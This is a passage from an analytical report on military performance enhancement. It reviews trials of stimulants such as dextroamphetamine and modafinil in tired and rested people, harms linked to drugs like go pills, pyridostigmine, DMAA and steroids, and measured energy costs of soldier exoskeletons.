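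In level flight, the average heading error was 1.6 degrees on the drug and 2.0 on the placebo, and the average airspeed error was 2.9 knots compared with 3.2. In descents, pilots missed their intended vertical speed by 192 feet per minute on the drug and 224 on the placebo. The three errors were 20%, 9% and 14% smaller on the drug. In two of 19 comparisons, the pilots flew worse on the drug.

The drug changed how pilots felt much more than how they flew. Their average fatigue rating fell from 13.9 to 6.3, and their vigor rating rose from 10.7 to 17.6. Questionnaire scores and heading errors are on different scales, so their percentage changes are only loosely comparable. But the contrast suggests why pilots in the wartime surveys were so enthusiastic.

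Caldwell found fewer significant effects of dextroamphetamine in the air than in the simulator. He thought turbulence, radio calls and traffic delays had made the measurements noisier, and that sunlight and walks to the airfield had kept even the placebo group more alert. Both explanations are plausible and would also apply to real operations. He didn't report how the pilots' flying on the drug compared with their flying when rested, so the trial can't show whether the drug fully restored their normal performance.

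The evidence for modafinil is similar. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* describes one trial in which ten pilots stayed awake for 37 hours and another in which six pilots flew a helicopter simulator during two 40-hour periods without sleep. In both, modafinil improved pilots' ratings of their own mood and alertness. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues, who reviewed this work before their own trial, say modafinil also sustained flight performance, while results for caffeine were mixed.

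*Modafinil improves alertness, vigilance, and executive function during simulated night shifts* (Walsh, Randazzo and colleagues, 2004) found benefits beyond alertness, with gains on three tests of executive function (the ability to plan, switch between tasks and resist distraction) but no consistent difference on other measures. These participants were also working through the night, so the gains were again a recovery from fatigue.

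### Differences between people

People differ widely in how they respond to these drugs, and average effects don't show this. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 11 Belgian student pilots, who each stayed awake through two nights. On one night they took 200 mg of modafinil at 8 p.m. and again eight hours later. On the other they took calcium tablets, which the researchers told them were slow-release caffeine. Because of Covid restrictions, the students did the tests online at home.

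The researchers first tested the students while they were still rested, at 10 a.m. on the first day, before any tablets. The average reaction time was 322 milliseconds before the modafinil night and 326 before the placebo night. At 4 a.m. it was 333 milliseconds on modafinil and 383 on the placebo, so modafinil prevented about four fifths of the slowing. But the drug did essentially nothing beyond restoring lost performance, since the average was never more than 4 milliseconds faster than the rested score.

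Some students benefited far more than others. Over the whole trial, modafinil sped up reactions by about 30 milliseconds on average, but the standard deviation of this benefit between students was about 41 milliseconds. To see whether the same students kept benefiting, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of all the variation in benefit that comes from differences between people:

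ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)  
ICC = 1720 / (1720 + 189) = 0.90

A score of 0.90 means that a student who gained a lot at one test usually gained a lot at the others. The score for feelings of sleepiness was only 0.19, so a student's drop in sleepiness at one hour did little to predict the drop at the next.

The responses were "stable" only in a narrow sense, because the researchers compared a single pair of nights. A student who happened to be exhausted on the placebo night would have looked like a strong responder at every test, but Van Cutsem and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the differences recurred. They also tried to link the response to a gene, but this analysis covered only four students and the result was the opposite of what earlier research had found. They therefore recommend giving each pilot a trial dose on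 the ground instead, as the RAF's doctors had recommended for Benzedrine in 1941.

The Belgian trial also raises the concern that modafinil may make people worse at judging their own performance. Students' predictions of how they would do were weakly related to their results on the placebo, but not on modafinil. The researchers see this as a possible sign of overconfidence, which some earlier studies of the drug had also found. They acknowledge that it could instead be because performance varied much less on modafinil, which left less to predict. Blinding also failed, since all 11 students knew which night they had taken modafinil. If the drug does impair self-assessment, operators who take it would be worse at judging when to hand over to someone else.

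In *Comparison of effects of modafinil and caffeine on fatigue-vulnerable and fatigue-resistant aircrew*, Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues (2024) examined who benefits most from the drugs. They sorted the same 32 Dutch volunteers into three groups by how many lapses they had on the placebo night. The most vulnerable group seemed to gain the most from both drugs, although the difference was statistically significant only for lapses.

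Part of this difference may be regression to the mean. The researchers used the placebo night both to identify the vulnerable volunteers and to measure their improvement. Anyone who had an unusually bad placebo night for some other reason would be classed as vulnerable and then appear to improve on the next visit, whatever was in the capsule.

Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues also found that, on several measures, vulnerable people who had taken a stimulant did no better than resistant people who had taken the placebo, and sometimes did worse. This result is harder to dismiss, although the sorting again makes the resistant group look slightly better than it is. It suggests that an air force could gain as much by choosing who flies at night as by giving out stimulants. The researchers ask whether fatigue tolerance should be part of pilot selection.

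### Stimulants in rested people

The trials more relevant to competing with AI are those that gave stimulants to well-rested people. Reviews of these trials describe small and uneven benefits. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* cites a systematic review in which modafinil improved attention even in well-rested people, but helped vigilance, memory and executive function significantly more in those who had lost sleep. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or executive function. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, compared methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine in healthy adults and found only a few benefits, each rather small and limited to a particular ability.

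Laboratory tests of memory or attention may not capture what people do at work, so two trials with more demanding tasks are especially useful. *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) reports a double-blind crossover trial with 39 male chess players. The players had twenty 15-minute games under each of four treatments, against a computer program adjusted to their strength.

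*Doping im Schachsport* (Wessendorf, 2026), a German review of doping in chess, reports that the players won 3.1% to 5.9% more on the stimulants, depending on the drug. This could be worth half a point in a nine-round tournament. But the players also thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time, which canceled part of the gain.

Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, help to put this into perspective. If the largest figure means that a player who used to score 50% now scores 55.9%, the improvement is

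400 × log₁₀(0.559 / 0.441) ≈ 41 points

Wessendorf gives the best chess programs a rating of about 3400 and Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, a rating of 2840. Even if Carlsen gained as much as the players in the trial, which is doubtful, the drug would close only about 7% of the gap.

It is also unclear whether the drugs improved play beyond the players' rested baseline or only offset fatigue. Twenty games take hours, so even players who arrive fresh may tire. In the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology's announcement, *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play*, the pharmacologist David Nutt linked the result to stimulants' long-known ability to reduce the effects of fatigue on attention.

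Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers, aged 18 to 35, the knapsack problem, a task that depends more on strategy. Each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The obvious approach, starting with the items that have the most value per kilogram, can produce a much less valuable set than the best one. Suppose the limit is 10 kg. One item weighs 6 kg and is worth $66, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth $50 each. The first item has the most value per kilogram, but packing it leaves no room for either of the others. The best solution is to pack the other two, for $100.

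The volunteers worked on eight such problems, with 10 or 12 items each. They tried each problem twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. They did this on four days at least a week apart, after taking 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo.

Volunteers on the drugs tried harder but did slightly worse. Methylphenidate added about 29 seconds to each attempt and dextroamphetamine about 19, and both led people to move items in and out of the knapsack six or seven more times. The increases with modafinil were smaller and not statistically significant. Volunteers found the best answer about half the time, with no significant difference between the drugs and the placebo, but the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. Each move achieved less on all three drugs because people's choices became more random. Their first full knapsack, which usually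 comes from a sensible first attempt, also had less in common with the best one.

Value fell by only about 0.3% of the best possible total, so this trial doesn't show that stimulants seriously impair thinking. The quality of effort fell more, by roughly as much as if the problems had been one and a half steps harder on the researchers' scale of zero to four.

Bowman and colleagues also found that people who made above-average use of their moves on the placebo tended to drop below average on the drugs, while weaker performers improved. Luck alone would not normally explain that drop, because it could bring the best performers closer to average on a second test but would not usually push them below it. The finding depends on a statistical model fitted to 40 people, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, stimulants would be least useful to strong performers, the people an organization would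 most want to compete with AI.

In 1938, Ranke's tired medical officers showed a similar pattern of more effort and less care on Pervitin. The knapsack trial suggests that rested people can respond this way too.

### A failed candidate: CX717

Since the established stimulants mainly fight sleepiness, some researchers looked for drugs that would improve thinking more directly. One candidate was CX717, an ampakine. Ampakines strengthen the response of certain receptors to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger. These receptors are involved in learning and memory, so strengthening their response might help rested people as well as tired ones.

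In monkeys, the drug CX717 seemed to do what an enhancement program would hope for, improving performance in rested animals and reversing the effects of sleep loss. Porrino, Daunais and colleagues (2005), in *Facilitation of Task Performance and Removal of the Effects of Sleep Deprivation*, trained 11 monkeys to look at a picture, wait up to 30 seconds and then pick it out from as many as six pictures. Alert monkeys chose correctly 75% of the time without the drug and about 90% with it. After 30 to 36 hours without sleep, they scored 63% without the drug and about 85% with it, which was higher than their normal rested score. Some of the researchers worked for Cortex Pharmaceuticals, which was developing the drug.

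The first test in people seemed to confirm it. Sixteen young men at the University of Surrey stayed awake for 27 hours on four occasions, taking one of three doses or a placebo each time. The company announced that the drug had improved performance, according to FDAnews' *Cortex Reports Positive Effects of CX717 in Human Sleep Deprivation Study*. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, then sponsored a larger trial, according to DefenceTalk's *DARPA to sponsor evaluation of the ampakine CX717*. *Ampakine (CX717) effects on performance and alertness during simulated night shift work* (2007) describes that trial, in which 48 volunteers worked four simulated night shifts in a row.

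The full results from Surrey were much less encouraging than the announcement. In the analyses planned in advance, no dose consistently improved performance or objective alertness. An improvement in attention appeared only in an exploratory analysis. Researchers who try enough analyses will often find something positive by chance, so such a result justifies little more than another trial. No armed force is known to have adopted CX717.

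The monkeys had practiced one task intensively and received the drug by injection, and either difference could explain why the benefit did not carry over. The case is a reason for caution about early results for other enhancements, because a drug can look very effective in animals, and good in a company's summary of its first human trial, and still fail to help people.

### Large and lasting gains

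None of these trials shows a large, lasting gain beyond people's rested baseline. The chess trial comes closest to showing a gain beyond baseline, but the gain was small and may have come from reducing fatigue. All the large effects occurred in people who had lost sleep.

Vigilance tests may be too easy to show whether a drug improves a rested person's performance. A rested pilot already responds to nearly every signal on the PVT, which leaves little room for improvement. The knapsack problem left much more, since volunteers failed to find the best answer about half the time, yet the drugs did not improve their results. Chess also leaves plenty of room for improvement.

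How long the benefits last is harder to judge because most of the trials ended within a day or two. In the longest study in the caffeine review, Special Forces soldiers chewed caffeine gum on three successive nights and slept for four hours each afternoon. When soldiers took repeated doses in exercises like this one, their vigilance stayed close to its level after normal sleep. But Caldwell warned that the benefits of dextroamphetamine might disappear after one or two days without sleep. The systematic review cited in *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* found that repeated doses of modafinil did not stop performance from declining during prolonged sleep deprivation.

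Wang and colleagues explain that the brain may respond to regular caffeine use by producing more adenosine receptors, so that users need more of the drug to get the same effect. None of these trials gave rested people a stimulant every day for months and measured whether they kept outperforming a placebo group, so there is almost no direct evidence that stimulants could permanently raise human performance. The short trials offer little reason to expect that they would.

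## Accidents, illness and deaths linked to performance drugs

Controlled trials are too small to reveal rare harms. In the Dutch air force trial, none of the 32 volunteers who took modafinil reported an adverse event. But if one person in 11 reacted badly to the drug, a group of 32 would still have about a 5% chance of including no one who did. A trial of that size would almost certainly miss a reaction that affected one person in 10,000, yet an armed force that gave the drug to 100,000 people could expect about ten cases.

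Harms this rare are usually discovered through individual accidents, illnesses and deaths. Investigators can reconstruct a case in detail, including who supplied the drug and whether anyone pressed the person to take it, but they can't tell how common the harm is because they study only the people who were harmed, not everyone who took the drug.

### The Tarnak Farm bombing

On the night of April 17, 2002, Major William Umbach and his wingman, Major Harry Schmidt, were flying two Illinois Air National Guard F-16s back from a patrol over Afghanistan. Near Kandahar, about six hours after takeoff, they saw gunfire on the ground. It came from Canadian infantry practicing at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda training camp. Their weapons could not threaten aircraft at that height.

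The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Chronology of Events*, part of the Canadian investigation, records the next few minutes to the second. At 21:23:34 Greenwich time, Schmidt asked to attack with his cannon. Controllers in a radar aircraft told him to stand by, and Umbach reminded him to make sure the target was not friendly. At 21:25:00 the controllers told the pilots to hold fire. Four seconds later Schmidt reported men on a road and a piece of artillery firing at the aircraft, and declared self-defense. He released a 500-pound bomb 35 seconds later, killing four soldiers and injuring eight. The controllers identified the troops as friendly ten seconds after the bomb landed.

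A joint American and Canadian board blamed both pilots for a failure of flight discipline and said that failings in their immediate chain of command had contributed (Kozaryn, 2002, *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*). The separate Canadian inquiry, the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry (2002), also called the pilots' actions the primary cause. Its *Detailed Findings* attribute those actions to Schmidt mistaking a ground exercise for anti-aircraft fire. In the board's view, he saw an artillery piece partly because he expected one. Neither the pilots nor the controllers knew about the firing range. The board also faulted the squadron's planning process, which had filtered out information that might have prevented the attack.

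The drug argument came from the defense. At a hearing in January 2003, Umbach's lawyer said the Air Force had issued the pilots amphetamines that may have impaired their judgment, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Pilots used pep pills before friendly fire bombing*. The two men faced up to 64 years in prison, so their lawyers had good reason to raise any explanation that might help. They also argued that the pilots had reacted reasonably to an apparent threat, which is in tension with the claim that the drug impaired their judgment.

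The Air Force dropped the manslaughter charges that June. Umbach accepted a reprimand and retired. In 2004 the general who decided Schmidt's case found him guilty of dereliction of duty and fined him $5,672. The general wrote that Schmidt had used self-defense as a pretext after losing patience with the controllers. *Tarnak Farm* (2014), an article on the flight doctors' site Go Flight Medicine, reprints the reprimand and much of the press coverage.

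None of these findings establishes whether the drug contributed. The finding about "flight discipline" does not explain why the pilots failed to maintain it. The Canadian board's summary and detailed findings do not mention stimulants, though officials removed some passages before publication. A tired man six hours into a night flight might be impatient and quick to see threats, but so might a confident pilot who had been warned of ambushes, or someone reacting badly to amphetamine.

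Scientists interviewed by the New York Times at the time disagreed about the drug's role. Charles Schuster, a former head of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, blamed sleep loss and thought that a dose of 5 or 10 milligrams would, if anything, have improved the pilots' performance. Jon Morgenstern, an addiction researcher, replied that nobody could rule out the drug, because it might have made the pilots feel more threatened. The trials support Schuster on the drug's average effect, but they can't rule out the possible effect Morgenstern described on two people in one stressful situation.

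The timing of the dose also matters, because the Air Force said the stimulating effect of a go pill wears off after about four hours. If Schmidt took a pill at takeoff, its effect would have been fading when he saw the gunfire, but if he took one on the way home, the effect could have been near its peak. Even an exact record of his doses would not show what he would have done without them.

The American general who led the investigation testified that no other aircraft in the Afghan air campaign had attacked immediately after spotting fire from the ground. Go pills were common on such flights, and 16 of the 19 F-16 pilots in Schultz and Miller's survey had used them. So amphetamine alone did not usually make pilots attack, which counts against it as a sufficient explanation for Schmidt's attack. It could still have contributed in combination with fatigue, missing information and his temperament.

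### The reply from military doctors

Military doctors respond that flying tired without stimulants is also dangerous. In Flying Safety (2003), the US Air Force's safety magazine, Caldwell and the physician Lex Brown noted that fatigue had contributed to 7.78% of the service's most serious mishaps between 1972 and 2000. They put sleep and sensible schedules first, and recommended stimulants only where sleep was impossible. They wrote that Dexedrine, the brand of dextroamphetamine that pilots used, was not a perfect solution, "but it certainly beats falling asleep at the controls".

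Their article opens with Colonel Gary Woltering's account of leading eight F-117s on an 18-hour flight to Kuwait in 1996. The pilots arrived short of fuel, in a sandstorm and a strong crosswind, but all landed safely. Woltering clearly valued the pills. But he recalled feeling the last one wear off as he approached the runway, so the drug had postponed his fatigue until the hardest part of the flight.

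Fatigue seems to have contributed to far more accidents than stimulants have. The Air Force news story *Program keeps pilots awake, alert* (Elliott, 2003) reported that fatigue had contributed to 391 accidents from 1991 to 2002, or about 33 a year. The chief of aerospace medicine for US air forces in Europe told Stars and Stripes, the military newspaper, that the Air Force had no documented case of amphetamines contributing to an accident.

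That comparison is less one-sided than it looks. An older Air Force study identified fatigue in only 101 accidents over 20 years, about five a year, apparently because it counted only the most serious ones. Pilots who take go pills are also nearly always tired. If one crashes, investigators can easily establish how long the pilot had been awake but can rarely separate the drug's effect from the effect of fatigue, so they are more likely to record fatigue.

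A lack of reported problems is also weak evidence that a drug is safe unless many people have taken it and someone has recorded the problems. The European headquarters had received only about a dozen requests for go pills in a year. According to GulfLINK's Air Force summary, no problems had been reported in three decades of use, but this is not very reassuring without formal data. Even if pilots had taken the pills on 1,000 flights without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 flights, which no air force would tolerate.

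Caldwell and Brown are probably right about the average case. In the crossover trials, which provide the best evidence, low doses usually helped exhausted pilots fly more accurately. But their argument assumes that a tired crew must fly. Commanders who can supply a second pilot or delay the mission have a better option than sending up a tired pilot, with or without the drug.

### How voluntary were the pills?

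Go pills were officially voluntary. Pilots tried the drug on the ground first, signed a consent form and decided for themselves whether to use it in flight. Captain Marc Garceau took two pills on a 13-hour F-16 flight to Florida in 2002, but he told Stars and Stripes that many of his fellow pilots had decided they didn't need them.

Refusing may have been harder before a combat mission. *Creating Supermen*, an article on the defense industry site Army Technology, reports that the consent form warned pilots they could be grounded if they declined. Air Force officials denied forcing anyone to take the pills, but told the New York Times that a commander and flight surgeon could consider a pilot's willingness to carry them when approving the pilot for a mission. *Human Performance Enhancement* (Scharre and Fish, 2018), a study for the US Army's research laboratory, describes service members as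 especially vulnerable to such pressure, whether or not a commander intends it.

One genuine form is enough to show that a policy put pressure on pilots, but it cannot show how many of them took a drug against their will.

Some senior officers objected to using the pills at all. Merrill McPeak, who banned go pills as Air Force chief of staff in 1992, told ABC News in *U.S. Combat Pilots on Speed* that anyone who needed a pill to face something tough was "in the wrong business". The Air Force reinstated the pills in 1996.

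### Pyridostigmine bromide in the Gulf War

The Gulf War troops who took pyridostigmine bromide (PB) had even less choice, because the US drug regulator had waived the requirement for their consent. PB was a protective drug, not an enhancement, but its use shows what can happen when an armed force gives a drug to a very large number of healthy people.

Nerve agents such as soman kill by permanently disabling an enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine, a chemical messenger between nerves and muscles. Pyridostigmine bromide (PB) temporarily binds to some of the enzyme, so the nerve agent cannot disable that share. The enzyme works again once the PB detaches. The protection is partial, and a poisoned soldier still needs antidotes.

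About 250,000 American troops took at least some pyridostigmine bromide (PB), usually as a 30-milligram tablet every eight hours. *Pyridostigmine Used as a Nerve Agent Pretreatment Under Wartime Conditions* (Keeler, Hurst and Dunn, 1991) draws on reports from the medical officers of units with 41,650 soldiers. About half the soldiers noticed side effects such as stomach cramps or an urgent need to urinate. Around 1% thought they needed medical attention, and fewer than 0.1%, or about 40 people, had to stop taking the tablets. Because the number of users was known, these figures give a rough rate of short-term side effects, which most case evidence cannot.

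The long-term effects are much harder to judge. After the war, at least a quarter of the nearly 700,000 American veterans developed Gulf War illness, a lasting combination of symptoms such as fatigue, pain and poor concentration. In 2000, the Institute of Medicine, the medical branch of the US national academies, found too little evidence to decide whether PB had any long-term effects. In 2008, a federal advisory committee concluded that PB and pesticides were causes of the illness.

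The disagreement persists largely because the Pentagon did not properly record who took the drug. Researchers have had to ask veterans years later how many tablets they took, and sick veterans may try harder to remember than healthy ones. The same troops encountered pesticides, smoke from oil fires and, in some places, traces of the nerve agent sarin. Pesticides and sarin can act on the same enzyme as PB, so they could plausibly cause similar symptoms.

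*Evaluation of a Gene–Environment Interaction of PON1 and Low-Level Nerve Agent Exposure with Gulf War Illness* (Haley, Kramer and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,016 veterans, half of them ill, and a gene that affects how well the body breaks down sarin. Hearing nerve-agent alarms during the war was most strongly linked to illness in veterans with the less protective form of the gene. Veterans did not know which form they had, so faulty memory cannot easily explain the pattern. The result strengthens the evidence that sarin contributed to the illness, but it does not rule out the anti-nerve-agent drug pyridostigmine bromide (PB), since many veterans had been exposed to both.

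In 1998 Congress decided that only the president could waive the requirement for troops to consent to such drugs. This made a repeat less likely, but it could not restore the missing records.

### DMAA and unsupervised supplements

DMAA (1,3-dimethylamylamine) is a stimulant that narrows blood vessels. Soldiers took it without orders or a prescription, in workout supplements sold in shops on their bases. US military stores withdrew the products in December 2011 after two soldiers who had used them died.

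*Death of Active Duty Soldiers Following Ingestion of Dietary Supplements Containing 1,3-Dimethylamylamine (DMAA)* (Eliason, Eichner and colleagues, 2012) describes two soldiers who died after collapsing during or after strenuous exercise and going into cardiac arrest. Tests found DMAA in both of their bodies. DMAA is a stimulant that raises blood pressure, so it could plausibly endanger someone exercising hard. In Britain, the drug was linked to the death of Claire Squires, a 30-year-old runner who collapsed near the end of the London Marathon.

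Still, a few young people die suddenly during exercise without taking anything. If 10% of soldiers used DMAA and 20 soldiers died during exercise for unrelated reasons, about two of the dead would be DMAA users by coincidence. To tell whether the drug added to the risk, researchers would need to know how many soldiers used it and how many non-users died.

Army Technology reported that the US Army disputed the link to the two deaths. In 2013, a Defense Department panel concluded that the evidence did not establish that DMAA had caused the deaths or other medical emergencies, but recommended keeping it out of military stores. That was sensible, because a harder workout was not worth a possible risk of death.

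Banning one ingredient did not solve the wider problem of unregulated supplement use. Scharre and Fish cite a 2015 survey in which 32% of US service members used dietary supplements, and an army officer who compared some soldiers' rooms to "mini-pharmacies". They argue that by selling supplements on bases without medical supervision, defense leaders had in effect encouraged unregulated enhancement, which carries the most risk and the least benefit.

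### Steroids and SEAL training

Unlike stimulants, anabolic steroids, which are related to testosterone, can raise healthy people well above their baseline. Scharre and Fish cite studies in which steroids increased strength by roughly 5% to 20%. They also note that powerlifting records are about 6% to 18% higher in competitions without drug tests, although different people enter the two kinds of event. Steroids also carry risks to the heart, liver and tendons. The strength gain is purely physical, so it would help a soldier carry armor but not compete with a computer at analyzing images.

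In 2008, 2.5% of US Army personnel said they had used steroids, which is illegal for them without a prescription. The true figure may be higher, since users have a reason not to admit it. The temptation to use steroids is probably strongest in special forces selection, where candidates compete for a few places through extreme physical tests.

Kyle Mullen, a 24-year-old Navy SEAL candidate, died on February 4, 2022, hours after completing Hell Week, several days of almost continuous exercise with very little sleep. The Navy attributed his death to acute pneumonia, with an enlarged heart as a contributing factor. Investigators found performance-enhancing drugs in his car but concluded that they had not contributed to his death. However, nobody screened him for some steroids because suitable blood and urine samples were not available.

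The official conclusion is therefore more confident than the evidence allows. Steroids can enlarge the heart, but so can years of hard training, and Mullen had been a college football player. The evidence of poor care is much stronger. A second Navy investigation, published in 2023, found serious failures in medical supervision and leadership. Mullen had needed oxygen during the last day of Hell Week, yet afterward sailors without medical training watched him in a barracks.

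According to the same investigation, one instructor told candidates not to use drugs, but added that they should not get caught with them in their barracks rooms. Some candidates took this as a hint that drug use was acceptable. The instructor may have meant it as a joke, but candidates who believed their rivals were using steroids would have felt pressure to do the same.

After Mullen's death, about 40 candidates tested positive for banned drugs or admitted using them, according to the New York Times. In September 2023 the Associated Press reported that 74 of about 2,500 candidates tested since February 2022, or roughly 3%, had elevated testosterone. Testosterone varies naturally, so a high level does not prove that someone took a drug, and testing for it can miss other drugs or earlier use.

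That November the Navy's special warfare command extended random testing to its whole force, including serving SEALs. Random tests can give a better estimate of how many people use these drugs, because they do not depend on someone dying or confessing. Estimating how many users come to harm would also require following their health for years.

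## Measured effects of exoskeletons on soldiers

An exoskeleton adds force from outside the body, with motors, springs or a rigid frame, so it does not have the risks to the heart and liver that steroids do. But several exoskeletons have made walking more tiring, and the better ones have saved only a modest share of the wearer's energy.

Researchers usually judge these devices by metabolic cost, the energy a body uses for an activity, which they calculate from the oxygen a person consumes and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Mooney, Rouse and Herr (2014), in *Autonomous exoskeleton reduces metabolic cost of human walking during load carriage*, tested a battery-powered ankle exoskeleton this way. Seven young men walked on a treadmill at 1.5 meters per second in a 23 kg vest, with and without the device. Standing in the vest used 1.85 watts per kilogram of body weight, and walking in it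 without the exoskeleton used 6.98. Walking itself therefore used 5.13 watts per kilogram, or about 431 watts for the average participant. The exoskeleton reduced this by 36 watts, or 8%.

Six of the seven men used less energy with the device, but results ranged from a 19% saving to a 2% increase. With only seven men, the true average saving could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 15%. Even so, Mooney and colleagues knew of no earlier leg exoskeleton carrying its own power supply that had reduced the energy people used to walk or run. The Russian engineer Nicholas Yagn had patented a spring-driven leg exoskeleton in 1890.

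### How a helpful machine can tire its wearer

An earlier frame that Herr helped to design passed 80% of the weight of a 36 kg pack to the ground, yet people used 10% more energy when they wore it. Wearers still have to move the frame itself, swinging its legs forward at every step.

The position of the extra weight also matters. Adding a kilogram to the foot increases the power a walker uses by about 15 watts, compared with about 3 watts at the waist, because the foot stops and starts with every step while the waist moves forward fairly steadily. This is a problem for designers because the ankle supplies more than half of the positive mechanical power in loaded walking. The joint that most needs help is therefore close to where a motor's weight adds most to the walker's effort.

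Exoskeletons can also change how people walk. Tendons normally store energy as they stretch and return it as they recoil, which makes walking efficient. A stiff frame, or one whose hinges don't line up with the wearer's joints, can interfere with this, and the muscles then have to make up for the lost energy.

Even a light and comfortable device has to push at the right moment, or the wearer's muscles work against it. David Perry, who worked on a pair of robotic shorts, says in Discover's *These Robotic Shorts Make Everyday Strolls Feel Like a Moving Airport Walkway* that walking and running need different pulls on the leg, and that mistiming a single step disrupts the wearer's movement. The right moment also changes with fatigue, speed, load and terrain, according to the U.S. Army's *Army study looks at how exoskeleton tech adapts to Soldiers*. Mooney and colleagues set their device to push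 43% of the way through each man's normal step cycle. The device did not adapt if the wearer's steps changed, and they suspected this had forced some men into an inefficient rhythm.

Finally, battery life limits powered exoskeletons. The ankle device drew about 49 watts, and its batteries could power it for 2.4 hours or 13 km of walking. After that, the wearer would be carrying four kilograms with no assistance. A power failure in a heavier machine could be dangerous. In *US Army (ARL & NSRDEC) Approach to Assessment of Exoskeleton Systems*, Boynton, Neugebauer and colleagues recommend a fail-safe that stops the weight of the device and its load from suddenly falling on the wearer.

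### The augmentation factor

Mooney and colleagues combined power and weight in a formula that estimates how many watts of metabolic energy a device will save at moderate walking speeds. They called the result the augmentation factor (AF):

AF = (p₊ + p_dis) / η − (β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + β₃m₃ + β₄m₄)

Here p₊ is the positive mechanical power that the device gives the wearer, averaged over a step cycle. If the device takes more mechanical energy out of the body than it puts in, p_dis is that net loss, written as a negative number. Otherwise p_dis is zero. η (eta) is the efficiency of muscle and tendon, which Mooney and colleagues set at 0.41. At that efficiency, the body uses about 100 watts of metabolic energy to produce 41 watts of mechanical power, so 41 watts from a motor can save 100 metabolic watts. The masses m₁ to m₄ are the kilograms that the device adds to the foot, shank (lower leg), thigh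 and waist, and each β is the penalty in watts per kilogram at that place. A positive AF predicts a saving and a negative one predicts extra effort.

The ankle device supplied 23 watts and had no net loss, so its useful contribution was 23 / 0.41 = 56 watts. The table shows its weight penalty next to that of the earlier frame with the 36 kg pack.

| Place on the body | Penalty per kg | Ankle device: mass | Ankle device: penalty | Earlier frame: mass | Earlier frame: penalty |
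|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | 14.8 W | 0.50 kg | 7.4 W | 1.41 kg | 20.9 W |
| Shank | 5.62 W | 1.75 kg | 9.8 W | 1.41 kg | 7.9 W |
| Thigh | 5.55 W | 0 kg | 0 W | 5.12 kg | 28.4 W |
| Waist | 3.33 W | 1.71 kg | 5.7 W | 3.66 kg | 12.2 W |
| Total | | 3.96 kg | 23 W | 11.60 kg | 69 W |

For the ankle device, the AF is 56 − 23 = 33 watts, close to the 36 watts that Mooney and colleagues measured. The earlier frame used springs and a damper instead of strong motors. It supplied 7 watts and had a net loss of 5 watts, so its useful contribution was (7 − 5) / 0.41 = 5 watts. Its AF was about −64 watts, compared with a measured change of −67 watts.

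The ankle device's success depended on where its designers put the weight. If all 3.96 kg had been on the feet, carrying it would have taken an extra 59 watts, enough to cancel the energy saving.

Batteries impose a similar limit on long missions. One set weighs 0.8 kg, so carrying a spare at the waist takes less than 3 watts. But on a patrol with 24 hours of walking and no recharging, each soldier would need ten sets. The nine spares would weigh 7.2 kg and take 24 watts to carry, leaving a saving of only 9 watts.

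The formula is useful for rejecting bad designs but less reliable for comparing good ones. Its predictions for six devices fit the measured results with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, but much of that fit comes from the contrast between very bad devices and mildly helpful ones. The formula predicted that one ankle device would reduce the wearer's energy use by 17 watts, and researchers measured a reduction of 10. It predicted that a knee device that generated electricity would increase energy use by 40 watts, and the measured increase was 62. The value of 0.41 also came from two of the six devices, so the comparison was not a fully independent test. The formula also assumes that the device pushes at a suitable moment and does not change the wearer's gait, which is often not the case.

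### The US Army's load-carrying test

Gregorczyk, Hasselquist and Schiffman (2010) measured how a prototype lower-body exoskeleton for carrying loads affected soldiers. Nine US Army participants walked on level ground at 1.34 meters per second, for eight minutes at a time, with loads of 20, 40 and 55 kg. They carried each load with and without the exoskeleton.

The exoskeleton raised oxygen use by 60% relative to body mass and by 41% relative to total mass, which includes the machine. The 60% figure is closer to what a soldier would notice, because body mass stays the same when someone puts on an exoskeleton. Even after allowing for the machine's weight, moving each kilogram took 41% more oxygen.

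The ratio of the two figures (1.60 / 1.41, or about 1.13) suggests that the exoskeleton added around 13% to the total mass. If oxygen use had risen only in proportion to mass, it would also have gone up by about 13%, so most of the increase must have come from where the weight sat and how the soldiers walked. They adopted a more flexed posture and hit the ground harder at each heel strike, which had a braking effect. Gregorczyk and colleagues attributed the increase to the device's weight, the distribution of that weight and the design features that changed the soldiers' gait.

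Eight minutes is much shorter than a march, and the trial tested only one prototype. But the engineering magazine Design World reported that earlier robotic prototypes for heavy combat loads had also made soldiers use more energy when they walked.

### Hardiman and the HULC

Control was a more basic problem than metabolic cost for the earliest powered suits. In the 1960s General Electric built Hardiman for the US Army and Navy, a hydraulic suit meant to let one person haul a thousand pounds (450 kg) over rough country. It could not go faster than two miles per hour because of "violent and uncontrollable motion by the machine", in the words of a 1971 report that the defense-technology site Laser Wars quotes in its history of military exoskeletons. A machine this strong has to follow its wearer's movements almost perfectly, since even a small error could injure the person inside.

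By 2010, designers could make a powered exoskeleton that a person could walk in. Lockheed Martin based its battery-powered hydraulic exoskeleton, the Human Universal Load Carrier (HULC), on a machine from a laboratory at Berkeley. The Berkeley machine weighed 36 kg, more than the 34 kg payload its user could carry while walking at 1.3 meters per second. Its designers did not show that it saved the wearer any energy.

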